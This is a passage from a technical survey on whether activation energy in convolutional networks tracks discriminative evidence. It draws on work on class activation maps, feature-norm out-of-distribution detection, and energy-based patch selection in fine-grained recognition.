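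*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) works out how far this freedom goes in networks with one hidden layer. Besides rescaling, a network can hold several copies of a feature that split its outgoing weights among them, or extra features whose effects on the output cancel. Suppose the car network had a fourth channel with zero weight for both classes. If that channel responded to the background with a value of 50, the background would have by far the highest energy, but the scores would not change.

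### What weight decay changes

A network can compute the same function with different channel scales, but training doesn't set those scales at random. Lebeurrier and colleagues note that two rescaled copies of a network generally follow different paths when training continues. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) shows that gradient descent with very small steps preserves the difference between the squared lengths of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, so an imbalance present at the start persists.

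Weight decay removes much of this freedom. It penalises the sum of squared weights, and among all rescaled versions of a channel, the penalty is lowest when the incoming and outgoing weight vectors have equal length. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) calls this the Neural Balance Theorem, and *PathProx* (2022) states that it applies to each channel in a CNN. A network that had fully minimised the penalty would therefore not contain a tenfold rescaling like the one above.

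Work by Theiss and colleagues partly supports treating a balanced network's energies as meaningful. Under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights removes features with no net effect and gives each remaining feature a size that matches its contribution to the network's function. But that contribution is the combined length of the feature's effects on all outputs, so a feature that raises every class score equally still counts as large.

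In the car example, suppose each of the three filters has incoming weights of length 1. The outgoing weights have lengths of 1.41 for channel 1 and 2.24 for each of the other two. Balancing every channel changes the energies to 7.1 for the wheel, 3.2 for the badge and 1.5 for the background. The wheel's lead shrinks a little, but the wheel still has the highest energy and still contributes zero to the margin.

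### What batch normalisation changes

Many CNNs place batch normalisation between the convolution and the ReLU. This step subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both computed over all locations and all images in the training batch. It then multiplies the result by a learned number $\gamma$ and adds another, $\beta$. Multiplying a filter's weights by 10 now has almost no effect, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor. But multiplying $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by 10 still rescales the channel, just as multiplying the filter's weights does without batch normalisation.

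Batch normalization usually starts with $\gamma$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0 (Summers and Dinneen, 2019, *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization*). Channels therefore begin training with the same spread and contribute more evenly to the energy sum, though their ranges can still differ a lot in a trained network.

Channels with equal spread can also have different peaks. If a channel takes one value at a fraction $p$ of locations and zero elsewhere, its normalised peak is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 1 if the channel responds at half of all locations and about 10 if it responds at 1% of them. Batch normalisation therefore tends to give rare features high energy. This probably helps the proxy when the rare feature is a distinctive badge and hurts it when the feature is an unusual object in the background.

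Weight decay also works differently in these networks. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) finds that it has no regularising effect on weights followed by normalisation and mainly changes the effective learning rate. Summers and Dinneen add that decay on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ matters only where some path to the output avoids further normalisation. The last normalised layer before the pooling has such a path, but some well-known training recipes turn off decay on $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The penalty on the classifier's weights then favours large channels, because a larger $\gamma$ is not penalised and allows smaller output weights.

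### Negative contributions

After ReLU, channel values are never negative, so a location can lower a class's score only through channels with negative output weights. In *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Bae, Noh and Kim (2020) found that these channels respond inside the object about as much as positively weighted channels do. They measured how much the channels in each group overlapped the objects' bounding boxes on ImageNet and CUB-200-2011, and the two distributions were almost identical.

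Their explanation is that different classes have similar parts. A channel that responds to a cat's body may have a positive weight for "cat" and a negative weight for "dog". In a picture of a dog, the channel also responds to the dog's body, because the two look alike, and this lowers the "dog" score. The dog's body then has high energy but contributes less to the "dog" score than its energy suggests, and may even lower that score.

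Bae and colleagues set the negative weights to zero when drawing the map so that it would cover the whole object. On CUB-200-2011 with VGG-16, the share of images with a correctly placed box rose from 53.7% to 64.3%. Classification accuracy stayed at 69.95% because the classifier still used all its weights, so the new map leaves out evidence that contributes to the classifier's decision.

In one example, energy does not reflect a difference between two parts of a bird. One channel responds to the head and another to the body, with similar peak values of around 60. The body covers more locations, so its pooled value is 9.9, against 2.5 for the head. Training compensates with output weights of 0.01 for the body and 0.04 for the head, so each channel adds about 0.1 to the score in total. At their peaks, the two parts have about the same energy from these channels, but the head contributes four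 times as much to the score per location.

### Energy and alignment on real birds

The class activation map is the product of a norm map (the energy at each location) and a similarity map (the cosine between the feature vector at each location and the class's weights). Kim and colleagues drew the two separately. In their pictures of birds, the norm map covers nearly the whole animal, including the wings, but the similarity map is low on the wings, so they almost vanish from the class activation map.

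They trace this to average pooling. The classifier receives only the pooled vector $g$, and its logit for class $k$, ignoring the bias, is $\lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert\cos(w_k, g)$. The length of $g$ is the same for every class, so it can change the softmax's confidence (some methods use it as a confidence score) but not which class scores highest. The class weight vectors vary little in length. Training therefore has to align $g$ with the weight vector of the right class, but nothing forces the features at each location on the bird to align with that vector.

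Their aim was to outline the object, so they treated the low alignment on the wings as a fault and trained it away. They added three losses to the usual classification loss:

- The similarity loss scales the norm map to run from 0 to 1. It raises the cosine wherever the scaled energy is above 0.6 and lowers it wherever the energy is below 0.1.
- The norm loss works the other way round, raising energy where the cosine is positive and lowering it where the cosine is negative.
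- The dropout loss randomly deletes the strongest locations from an earlier feature map and penalises any change in the final one, which spreads activation more evenly over the object.

The network trains with only the classification and dropout losses for the first few epochs, because the similarity loss needs a reasonable energy map to start from. The similarity loss uses high energy as a stand-in for the object, on the grounds that high activation implies a cue for classification. The method therefore assumes that high-energy locations should support the class, and it trains the network to make them do so.

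The main evaluation measure is localisation accuracy with the true class given, which is the share of images whose predicted box has an intersection over union of more than 50% with the real one. On CUB-200-2011 with VGG-16, the full method scores 93.17%, against 56.00% for the plain class activation map, a figure taken from earlier work. The method's own network scores 60.74% without the three losses.

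| Added losses | Localisation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60.74 |
| Dropout | 75.06 |
| Similarity | 76.10 |
| Similarity and norm | 81.93 |
| Dropout and similarity | 85.35 |
| All three | 93.17 |

Part of the gap comes from how the box is drawn. On a benchmark that gives each method its best threshold, the plain map scores 73.1% and their method scores 93.2%. When the predicted box must overlap the true box by at least 70%, the scores fall to 21.2% and 47.8%. On ImageNet with VGG-16, their method reaches 68.92%, just under four points above the best earlier result they list.

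After this training, the choice of map used to produce the box makes little difference. The norm map alone scores 91.96%, the similarity map 93.13% and the full class activation map 93.17%. Energy is a very good indicator of what contributes to the true class in this network, but only because two of the losses made the maps match. The result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary networks, where Kim and colleagues found the mismatch.

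### Better boxes are not better evidence

The localisation score is higher when a map covers the whole bird, but covering the whole bird doesn't help to tell one species from another. If two species differed only in the beak, a map that marked just the beak would show the discriminative evidence perfectly, yet its box would count as wrong.

Localisation and classification appear to be largely separate abilities in Kim and colleagues' results. The box and the predicted class were both correct for 46.95% of images without the three losses and 70.83% with them. Dividing these rates by the localisation accuracy gives the share of well-localised images that the network also classified correctly. That share was 77% without the losses and 76% with them, so classification did not improve even though the network localised the bird much better.

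Kim, Choe and colleagues tested whether class activation maps can pick out the body parts that distinguish similar bird species. They took 191 pairs of species that differ in at most three parts, according to the dataset's annotations, and marked those parts in each image. They subtracted one species' map from the other's and scored how well the result matched the marked pixels. Ordinary class activation maps scored 29.6, while their own method, CALM, which trains the network to treat the location of the cue as an unknown to be inferred, scored 34.3. The marked parts are where annotators see a difference, which may not be what the network uses, but they are much closer to discriminative evidence than a box around the bird.

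On whole-bird localisation, the order reversed, with CALM scoring 52.5% and class activation maps 61.1%. CALM rose to 65.4% only when Kim, Choe and colleagues summed its maps for all 200 species. The summed map locates the bird by showing evidence for any species, which discards the information about which species it is. Energy is also class-agnostic, which may explain the wide coverage of the norm maps.

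Another limit of the alignment losses is that they raise a location's cosine with the true class without accounting for any rise in its cosine with a similar class. Zhang and colleagues found that some pairs of fine-grained classes have very similar output weights. If two species form such a pair, a wing location that aligns with one will also align with the other, and most of its added contribution will cancel in the margin between their scores.

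### When the two rankings agree

The decomposition also works for the difference between two classes:

$$(w_A - w_B)\cdot x_u = \lVert w_A - w_B\rVert \; E_u \; \cos\varphi_u$$

where $\varphi_u$ is the angle between the location vector and the difference $w_A - w_B$. If $\cos\varphi_u$ were the same positive number everywhere, energy and margin contribution would rank the locations identically. That is more than a real network will offer, but a weaker condition is enough. Suppose location 1 has more energy than location 2 and both cosines are positive. The two rankings agree on this pair as long as

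$$\frac{\cos\varphi_2}{\cos\varphi_1} < \frac{E_1}{E_2}$$

so the lower-energy location may be better aligned, but not by a larger factor than the one by which it trails in energy. In the car example, the wheel has 2.7 times the badge's energy, and the badge's cosine is 0.63. The wheel would have needed a cosine above 0.24 to deserve first place, and it has zero.

Classes with little in common are the most likely to meet this condition. Most channels that respond strongly to a dog should raise the "dog" score more than the "truck" score, and if the background responds weakly, the highest-energy locations will mostly be the discriminative ones. Two bird species share most of their parts, so much of the energy comes from channels with nearly equal weights for both species, and $\cos\varphi_u$ can be close to zero where energy is highest.

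The formula is exact only for the feature map that goes into the average pooling. Wang and colleagues take energy from VGG-16's tenth convolutional layer, where several more layers lie between a location and the score. The effect of a small change at that layer depends on the gradient, which varies across locations and images. No single weight vector like $w_A - w_B$ applies to all locations, so two locations with the same location vector can affect the margin differently.

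Whether high-energy regions match the discriminative evidence also depends on which class the image is compared with. Zhang and colleagues show a bird with a yellow neck and chest, which an ordinary Grad-CAM map highlights. Three similar species also have yellow on the body, and comparing the bird with each one highlights the wing, the head and the back, respectively. An energy map ranks regions the same way for all three comparisons, so it can rank the most discriminative region first in at most one.

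## Why training raises energy on familiar content

A location's energy limits how much that location can add to a class score, so energy would be a good guide if training tended to raise it on useful content. The best theoretical reason to expect this comes from research on out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike those in the training data. A network trained on animals and vehicles will assign a photograph of a house number to one of its classes, sometimes with high confidence, so its users need another sign that the input is unfamiliar. One candidate is the feature norm, the length of the vector that represents the whole image at some layer. It is calculated in the same way as energy, but for the whole image instead of for each location.

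Since 2018, several groups have reported that the feature norm tends to be larger for images like those in the training set. Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) try to explain why in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

### Length and confidence

A simple explanation starts by separating how the length and direction of the feature vector affect each logit. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, interpret the direction as the image's agreement with each class and the length as the network's overall confidence. If an image has logits of 2 and 1, the first class has a probability of 73%. Doubling the vector's length without changing its direction makes the logits 4 and 2 and raises that probability to 88%.

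The training loss falls as the probability of the right class approaches 1, so a longer feature vector reduces the loss on any image that the network already classifies correctly. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Yu, Shin and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason that training increases the vector's norm.

Park and colleagues object that norms don't always grow during training. In their example, a network trained with weight decay ends up with smaller norms overall, yet familiar images still have clearly larger norms than unfamiliar ones. Growth alone doesn't explain that gap.

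### The hidden classifier

Their own explanation concerns fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before. Once a given input has fixed which ReLUs are on and which are off, the layers above are a chain of matrix multiplications, which one can multiply out into a single matrix. Each logit is then a weighted sum of the values $a_i$ in whichever hidden layer we choose:

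$$z_k(x) = \sum_i c_{k,i}(x)\, a_i$$

The number $c_{k,i}(x)$ is the effective weight of unit $i$ for class $k$. It depends on the input $x$ because different inputs activate different units in the layers above. The last hidden layer has no such units above it, so its effective weights are the output weights.

Park and colleagues replace every effective weight with its sign, so that $b_{k,i}$ is 1 if $c_{k,i}$ is positive and −1 otherwise. This gives the hidden classifier, whose logits are

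$$h_k(x) = \sum_i b_{k,i}\, a_i$$

This classifier is useful because its hidden logit $h_k$ can't exceed the L1 norm of the activations, although nobody trains it or uses its predictions. After ReLU, the L1 norm is the sum of the activations, and $h_k$ is the same sum with some terms subtracted instead of added. The two are equal if every active unit has a positive effective weight for class $k$.

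The theorem makes the slightly stronger assumption that the active units are exactly those with positive effective weights for the true class, and that the hidden logits of all other classes are negative. The L1 norm then equals the hidden classifier's largest logit, a measure of its confidence. Training pushes the network towards meeting this assumption because activating units that favour the true class raises its logit, as does silencing units that count against it.

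If the match is imperfect, the error has a limit:

$$0 \le \lVert a\rVert_1 - h_k(x) \le \lVert a\rVert_\infty\, \lVert s - b_k\rVert_1$$

Here $\lVert a\rVert_\infty$ is the largest activation, and $s_i$ is 1 for an active unit and −1 for an inactive one. Each unit whose state doesn't match its sign adds 2 to the last factor.

### A numerical example

Suppose the last hidden layer has four units. The first two have positive output weights for "cat" and negative ones for "truck", and the last two have the opposite signs. The table shows five made-up images.

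| Image | Activations | L1 norm | Hidden logit, cat | Hidden logit, truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | (4, 3, 0, 0) | 7 | 7 | −7 |
| Clear truck | (0, 0, 2, 5) | 7 | −7 | 7 |
| Cat beside a wheel | (4, 3, 1, 0) | 8 | 6 | −6 |
| Faint unfamiliar image | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong unfamiliar image | (3, 0, 4, 0) | 7 | −1 | 1 |

The clear cat and the clear truck have the same norm, so the norm reflects the hidden classifier's confidence but not the class. For the cat beside a wheel, one active unit has the wrong sign. The gap between the norm and the "cat" logit is 2, well within the limit of 4 × 2 = 8. Adding the wheel raises the norm from 7 to 8 but lowers the hidden classifier's confidence from 7 to 6.

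The strong unfamiliar image has the same norm as the clear cat, but its hidden logit is close to zero. A large hidden logit guarantees a large norm, but not the reverse. To conclude that unfamiliar images have smaller norms, we need to assume that the hidden classifier has low confidence on them and that few of their active units have mismatched signs. Park and colleagues take the first assumption from earlier theory about classifiers, which itself holds only under certain conditions.

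The theorem is also about the L1 norm, which corresponds to the channel sum. Vectors with the same sum can differ widely in energy, so the theorem constrains energy only loosely.

Park and colleagues tested the theory on a network with five hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10. During training, the hidden classifiers became more accurate and more confident, the signs matched better, and the gap between the norm and the largest hidden logit shrank. The gap didn't follow the mismatch exactly. They attribute this to sign matching being sufficient but not necessary. With ReLU, for instance, a mismatch on an inactive unit counts towards the limit but doesn't affect the gap, because the unit's activation is zero.

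### Random labels also work

The theorem does not require the classes to be meaningful. To test this, Park and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 photographs five times with different labels. They compared the L1 norm of the last hidden layer on those photographs with the norm on six other datasets, including house numbers, textures and scenes.

| Labels in training | Does the norm separate unfamiliar images from the training images? | Does it also work for new CIFAR-10 images? |
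|---|---|---|
| True classes | Yes | Yes |
| A separate class for each image, with altered copies | Yes | Yes |
| A separate class for each image, without copies | Yes | No |
| Two classes assigned at random | Yes | No |
| One class for everything | No | No |

The network with random labels had to memorise an arbitrary division of the photographs into two classes, and its norm still separated those photographs from unfamiliar images. The network with only one class had nothing to distinguish, and its norm did not separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Both networks trained on the same photographs, so exposure to an image isn't enough to raise its norm; the labels must also require the network to tell images apart.

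The effect carried over to new photographs only when the images within a class also had something in common. True classes and altered copies of a single image met this condition, but random classes did not. A large norm in the network trained on random classes therefore meant only that the network had memorised the photograph.

Park and colleagues also measured how much the units' on/off states varied across images. This variation grew during training in the four networks that had to discriminate and collapsed in the one that didn't. Among the four, greater variation was associated with better detection.

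They call the norm class-agnostic both because its formula leaves out the class and because the effect appears whatever the classes are. A large norm is therefore a sign that an image resembles those the network learned to tell apart, regardless of which distinctions matter for the current task. Content that helped separate cars from dogs can still produce strong responses when the task is to separate one car model from another, as the wheel of the Volkswagen Beetle did before any training on car models.

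### Inactive units

The norm also doesn't capture part of what training does. Raising the true class's hidden logit means activating the units with positive signs and deactivating those with negative signs. ReLU sets every deactivated unit to zero, which adds nothing to the norm. But Park and colleagues found that familiar images leave more units inactive than unfamiliar ones do, so the number of zeros helps distinguish the two.

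Their negative-aware norm divides the L1 norm by the number of active units, $\lVert a\rVert_0$:

$$\lVert a\rVert_{\text{NAN}} = \frac{\lVert a\rVert_1}{\lVert a\rVert_0}$$

After ReLU, this is the average value of the active units. The clear cat, (4, 3, 0, 0), scores 3.5, while an image with activations (2, 2, 2, 1) has the same L1 norm but scores 1.75. The correction doesn't distinguish the clear cat from the strong unfamiliar image, (3, 0, 4, 0), which also scores 3.5.

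In work on image search, Kalantidis and colleagues speculated that places where many channels are active together are more discriminative. The negative-aware norm conflicts with that guess, because under it a large number of active units is a sign that an image is unfamiliar.

The field measures success with AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50%. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that are classed as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones, so lower is better. The table gives both in per cent. The projection head is a small stack of fully connected layers on top of the convolutional network.

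| Network and layer | AUROC, L1 norm | AUROC, negative-aware | FPR95, L1 norm | FPR95, negative-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, projection head | 92.4 | 94.9 | 43.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10, average pooling | 93.3 | 93.6 | 40.4 | 38.9 |
| ImageNet, projection head | 58.0 | 92.3 | 95.2 | 31.6 |
| ImageNet, average pooling | 87.1 | 86.3 | 44.7 | 46.6 |

In the projection head of the ImageNet network, the plain norm was little better than guessing, and almost all the useful information was in the number of inactive units. After average pooling, the correction made hardly any difference, probably because a channel's average is zero only if it is inactive at every location, so pooling removes most of the zeros. The ratio might be more useful at single locations, where zeros are at least as common, but the scores in these experiments are only for whole images.

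With the projection head, the negative-aware norm did better on average than the other detectors in the ImageNet comparison. The next best had an FPR95 of 37.0%, and the largest softmax probability had 50.1%. The norm also worked on a network trained without class labels, with an AUROC of 87.6%. It was weak on texture photographs, where it reached 88.1%, against 97.0% for a method based on distance from the training data. Park and colleagues explain that the norm is a kind of classifier confidence, and classifiers can be overconfident about images far from their training data.

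### Which layer to measure

The theorem applies to any hidden layer, but some layers separate familiar from unfamiliar images much better than others. Yu and colleagues measured the norm of whole feature maps in CNNs. For each channel, they squared the positive values, summed the squares over all locations and took the square root. They then averaged the results over the channels to get one number for each block, a design unit made up of one or more layers.

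In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, unfamiliar images strongly activated the last block, which made them hard to tell from familiar ones. The block before it separated the two better. To choose a block without needing unfamiliar images, Yu and colleagues cut each training image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffle the pieces. This keeps most of the texture and edges but destroys the object. They pick the block with the largest ratio of the original images' norms to the shuffled images' norms.

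| Network | Training data | Chosen block | FPR95 with its norm (%) | FPR95 of the best other method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | Second to last | 25.7 | 29.1 |
| WRN28 | CIFAR-10 | Second to last | 13.5 | 28.7 |
| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | Third to last | 39.3 | 46.5 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | Second to last | 35.5 | 31.4 |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | Last | 27.6 | 53.5 |
| MobileNetV3 | ImageNet | Last | 35.6 | 49.4 |

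The norm of the chosen block beat the other methods on five of the six networks. It also improved some of those methods. When Yu and colleagues kept the direction of ResNet18's final feature vector but replaced its length with the norm of the chosen block, the FPR95 of ODIN, an existing detector, fell from 29.1% to 16.0%.

Energy has an exact link to the class score only in the last block's feature map, which goes into the average pooling. But in four of these six networks, the norm best separated familiar from unfamiliar images in an earlier block.

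The results also depended on how much detail the unfamiliar images contained. House numbers are visually simple, and their norms were low in every block except the last. Some detailed scenes had higher norms than familiar images in the early blocks and lower norms only in deeper blocks. Early blocks respond to edges, so a high norm there can simply reflect the amount of detail in an image. On Places365, a dataset of scenes about as detailed as the CIFAR-10 photographs, the method accepted 62.5% of unfamiliar images as familiar on ResNet18, slightly more than when using the largest softmax probability.

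Even the order of operations within a block affected the results. Moving batch normalisation and ReLU ahead of the convolution in ResNet18 reduced the average FPR95 from 25.7% to 21.0%, although the result for textures got worse.

It isn't clear how general the advantage of earlier layers is. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tried intermediate layers with a different detector, which replaces an image's activations with reference values according to their rank. Intermediate layers gave a noticeable improvement over the network's second-to-last layer only for CIFAR-10.

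### When unfamiliar images have larger norms

The most serious evidence against the familiarity explanation comes from larger networks. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, plotted the norms for a range of publicly available ImageNet models, including many transformers. Natural photographs of things outside the ImageNet classes often had larger norms than ImageNet photographs, while artificial images such as noise tended to have smaller ones. They add that images with little colour variation often produce small activations throughout a network.

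They conclude that the pattern described by Park and colleagues doesn't hold generally and attribute it to simple networks and very long training. Norms also varied strongly between ImageNet classes and between images of the same class. A norm that is typical for one class could therefore be unusually high for another.

Müller and Hein found that discarding the norm usually improved their detector, which measures how far an image's vector lies from the average of the nearest class, allowing for the spread of the data. Scaling every vector to length 1 before measuring this distance reduced the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, with improvements on 41 of 44 models. One of the three exceptions was a ResNet-50, whose FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%.

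*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a different result using a different score. Removing part of the norm's influence widened the average gap between familiar and unfamiliar images from 0.90 to 1.01, but removing all of it severely damaged detection. So the norm carries some information about familiarity, but the value of keeping it depends on the rest of the method.

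Other recent work supports the original pattern. *DAVIS* (2026) reports that the mean, standard deviation and maximum of the activations were higher for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones in most feature dimensions, and that the maximum separated the two groups better than the mean did. Using a CIFAR-10 classifier, Cook and colleagues trained a model to estimate how typical a vector's direction is, ignoring its length. Images with more typical directions also had longer vectors and were more likely to be classified correctly. This is encouraging for energy as a proxy because it suggests that length and alignment can rise together, at least for whole images.

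The evidence fits confidence a little better than familiarity. *BootOOD* (2025) uses blends of training images as stand-ins for unfamiliar ones, because the blends' vectors point between the classes and lie closer to the centre of the data. Everything in such a blend is familiar, but the mixture doesn't clearly belong to either class. In the example above, averaging the vectors of the clear cat and the clear truck gives (2, 1.5, 1, 2.5), which still sums to 7 but has an L2 length of only 3.7, compared with 5 and 5.4 for the originals.

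We have to look at which channels are active to find out which class an image belongs to. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) computed simple statistics for each channel of a convolutional layer in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, such as its largest activation and the fraction of locations where it was active. The images formed separate clusters by class when these statistics were plotted in two dimensions. A norm adds the channels together, which discards most of this information.

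### From whole images to single locations

In all of these results, each image gets one score. An energy map compares locations within an image, and Park and colleagues don't prove that the theorem justifies such a map. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) notes a similar gap between scores for whole inputs and scores for individual objects. A detector's confidence in an object depends on the size and position of its box, a complication that whole-image scores don't have.

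In a CNN with average pooling, one can take the argument part of the way. No values are negative after ReLU, so the L1 norm of the pooled vector $g$ is

$$\lVert g\rVert_1 = \sum_c \frac{1}{N}\sum_u x_{u,c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_u\left(\sum_c x_{u,c}\right)$$

This is the average of the channel-sum map, so a large norm for the whole image means the map is high on average, but not necessarily in the right places.

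If the theorem's condition held exactly for the pooled vector, every channel active anywhere in the image would have a positive output weight for the true class. Each location's channel sum, divided by $N$, would then equal its contribution to the hidden classifier's logit for that class. The map would be a class activation map that used only the signs of the weights.

Ordinary networks don't seem close to meeting the exact condition, since Bae and colleagues found that channels with negative weights also respond inside the object. The sizes of the weights matter too. Even under the exact condition, the hidden logits of rival classes have to be negative only for the image as a whole, so a single location, such as a wheel, could still support two car models equally.

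Familiarity also does little to distinguish an object from its usual background. If most of the sheep in the training set stand on grass, grass is as familiar as sheep, and training could raise energy on both.

Some evidence suggests that norms can distinguish regions. Park and colleagues cite work in which the norm separated people from their surroundings. That work was on person search, which means finding a particular person in photographs of whole scenes. But person-search systems learn from boxes drawn around people, whereas an ordinary classifier receives only one label for the whole image.

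## Choosing image patches by energy in fine-grained recognition

If high-energy regions carry discriminative evidence, a classifier should improve when it also receives enlarged crops of them. Fine-grained classification is a good test of this because the details that distinguish classes are small and labelling them by hand takes experts' time. Several methods choose patches by activation strength and need at most a class label for each training image.

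### Patch detectors in DFL-CNN

Wang and colleagues published the final version of their network, DFL-CNN (for "discriminative filter learning"), in 2018. It treats each location vector in the output of VGG-16's tenth convolutional layer as a description of one 92 × 92 pixel patch and detects particular kinds of patch with 1 × 1 filters. Each filter covers one location at a time, so its response at location $u$ is, apart from a constant, $f\cdot x_u$, the dot product of its weights and the location vector. The response therefore depends on both the vector's energy and its alignment with the filter, as in a class activation map. Global max pooling then keeps only each filter's strongest response in the image.

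DFL-CNN has ten of these filters per class, or 2,000 for the 200 kinds of bird in CUB-200-2011. Its prediction combines three sets of class scores:

- The patch stream computes scores from the pooled responses of all the filters.
- The global stream keeps the rest of VGG-16, which covers the whole image.
- The side branch averages the ten responses belonging to each class and uses the averages as scores.

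Wang and colleagues also train the network on the side branch's errors, which they call filter supervision. No learned weights stand between the filters and this loss, so reducing it requires each class's filters to respond more strongly to their own class than the other filters do. If the filters start from random weights, though, training can get stuck in a useless state where all the averages are close to zero or to some constant. To avoid this, they start the filters from real patches, which they choose by energy:

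1. Run the training images of one class through a VGG-16 trained only on ImageNet, and compute the energy at every location.
2. Select high-energy location vectors by non-maximum suppression: take the highest-energy patch, discard any patch that overlaps it by more than a small amount, and repeat with what is left.
3. Group the selected vectors by k-means, which finds a set number of cluster centres such that each centre is the average of the vectors nearest to it.
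4. Whiten the centres, which means rescaling them according to how the channels vary together, so that common patterns count for less.
5. Scale each centre to length 1 and use it as the starting weights of one of the class's filters.

Step 2 matters because neighbouring patches are only 8 pixels apart and share 84 of their 92 columns of pixels. Without suppression, the top patches would mostly show the same spot.

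Energy determines which patches the filters start from, but it doesn't measure how well a patch distinguishes one class from another. If wheels have high energy in most photographs of cars, most car classes will start with a wheel detector. Whitening may weaken these shared detectors, and filter supervision penalises them later. Wang and colleagues call energy a "reasonable indicator" for choosing these initial patches, and this step needs little more than that. CUB-200-2011 has about 30 training images per species, so clustering can tolerate some useless patches, and training adjusts all the filters afterwards.

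### How much the energy step contributes

Wang and colleagues trained DFL-CNN on CUB-200-2011 with and without the two components:

| Starting weights of the filters | Filter supervision | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 82.2 |
| From high-energy patches | No | 84.4 |
| From high-energy patches | Yes | 85.8 |
| Random | Yes | Patch stream failed to converge |

Starting the filters from high-energy patches instead of random numbers adds 2.2 points, or about 127 of the 5,794 test images. Wang and colleagues report no run that starts from randomly chosen or low-energy patches and then clusters, whitens and scales them in the same way. Those filters would also begin as real location vectors, sorted by class and spread over several clusters, and they might recover most of the 2.2 points. The gain comes from the whole procedure, and these runs don't show how much of it is due to energy.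 Similarly, the failed run shows that filter supervision needs a sensible starting point, but not that the starting patches must have high energy.

Good initial filters are also not enough. The run with average pooling started with the same filters and reached 80.4%, almost the same as the 80.3% that the full model's global stream achieves alone. The patch stream added almost nothing in that run, so the type of pooling seems to matter more than how the filters are initialized.

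When DFL-CNN runs, its filters' responses select the patches, and energy has no separate role. The patch stream alone scores 82.0%, the patch and global streams together 84.9%, and all three parts 85.8%. Cropping the photographs to hand-drawn boxes around the birds improves an ordinary fine-tuned VGG-16 from 74.5% to 79.8% but barely changes DFL-CNN, which scores 85.7% with the boxes. The trained filters apparently respond to little of the background even without cropping.

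Many of the selected patches look sensible. One filter for the Tesla Model S responds to the car's distinctive tail, and others respond to headlights, air intakes or a black side stripe. The method can also fail. One filter responds to licence plates, which appear on cars of every model.

### Energy maps before and after training

Wang and colleagues also compared energy maps from the tenth layer before and after training DFL-CNN. In the network trained only on ImageNet, energy was high on round shapes such as wheels, on brick patterns and, in one photograph, on a person near the car. After training, energy shifted from the wheels of one car to its front and roof. Energy decreased on the bricks, and the person was no longer in a high-energy region. In another photograph, energy was mostly on the grille before training and on both the grille and the fog light afterward.

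The bird pictures show a similar change. In one, a large high-energy region on the branches shrank and the energy became concentrated on a distinctive spot of colour. In the other, energy increased on the black-and-white wing and tail that distinguish the species.

A plausible mechanism follows from the formula for a filter's response. The gradient of $f\cdot x$ with respect to $x$ is $f$, so training that strengthens the response tends to move the location vector a small distance $\eta$ in the direction of $f$. Its squared length becomes

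$$\lVert x+\eta f\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + 2\eta\, f\cdot x + \eta^2\lVert f\rVert^2$$

which is larger than before whenever the response was positive. Weakening a positive response by a small step has the opposite effect. A patch that excites only the right class's filters should therefore gain energy, while a wheel that excites the filters of many car models should gain less or lose some. This is only a tendency, since training changes the weights of earlier layers and not the location vectors themselves.

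Energy probably becomes a better guide to discriminative patches once the network has learned the classes. DFL-CNN needs that guide earlier, when the map still highlights wheels and bystanders. There is also little evidence for the improvement. The published maps show a row of cars and two birds that Wang and colleagues selected, and they don't measure how often energy moved to discriminative patches. The change may also depend on the filters attached to the mapped layer, so it might not happen in a network with ordinary fine-tuning.

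### Finding the whole object

DFL-CNN looks for small patches, but activation strength can also locate the whole object. SCDA, the method in *Selective Convolutional Descriptor Aggregation for Fine-Grained Image Retrieval*, does this for image search with a VGG-16 trained only on ImageNet. It first keeps the locations in the final feature map whose channel sum is above the mean for that image.

Some locations exceed the mean in any image where the sums differ, so SCDA finds an "object" even in a picture without one. The selected locations often include patches of plants, cloud or grass. SCDA therefore groups touching locations and keeps only the largest group, on the grounds that stray patches are usually smaller than the object. About 40 location vectors remain for a typical bird image.

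The table shows how often the smallest box around the selected locations had an intersection over union above 50% with the true box. The last column gives results for an earlier method that finds objects by matching candidate boxes across images, without a neural network.

| Dataset | Largest group only (%) | All locations above the mean (%) | Earlier method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 76.8 | 45.2 | 69.4 |
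| Stanford Dogs | 78.9 | 68.7 | 36.2 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 94.9 | 59.8 | 42.1 |
| Stanford Cars | 91.0 | 79.4 | 93.1 |

With the threshold alone, fewer than half of the bird boxes are correct. This understates the quality of the activations, because one stray location in a corner can stretch the box across the whole picture. Still, a good part of SCDA's success comes from assuming that the object is in one piece and larger than any distraction. Using the threshold alone reduces box accuracy most for birds and aircraft, which usually fill less than half of the image. On cars, which tend to fill more of the image, the older method does slightly better than SCDA.

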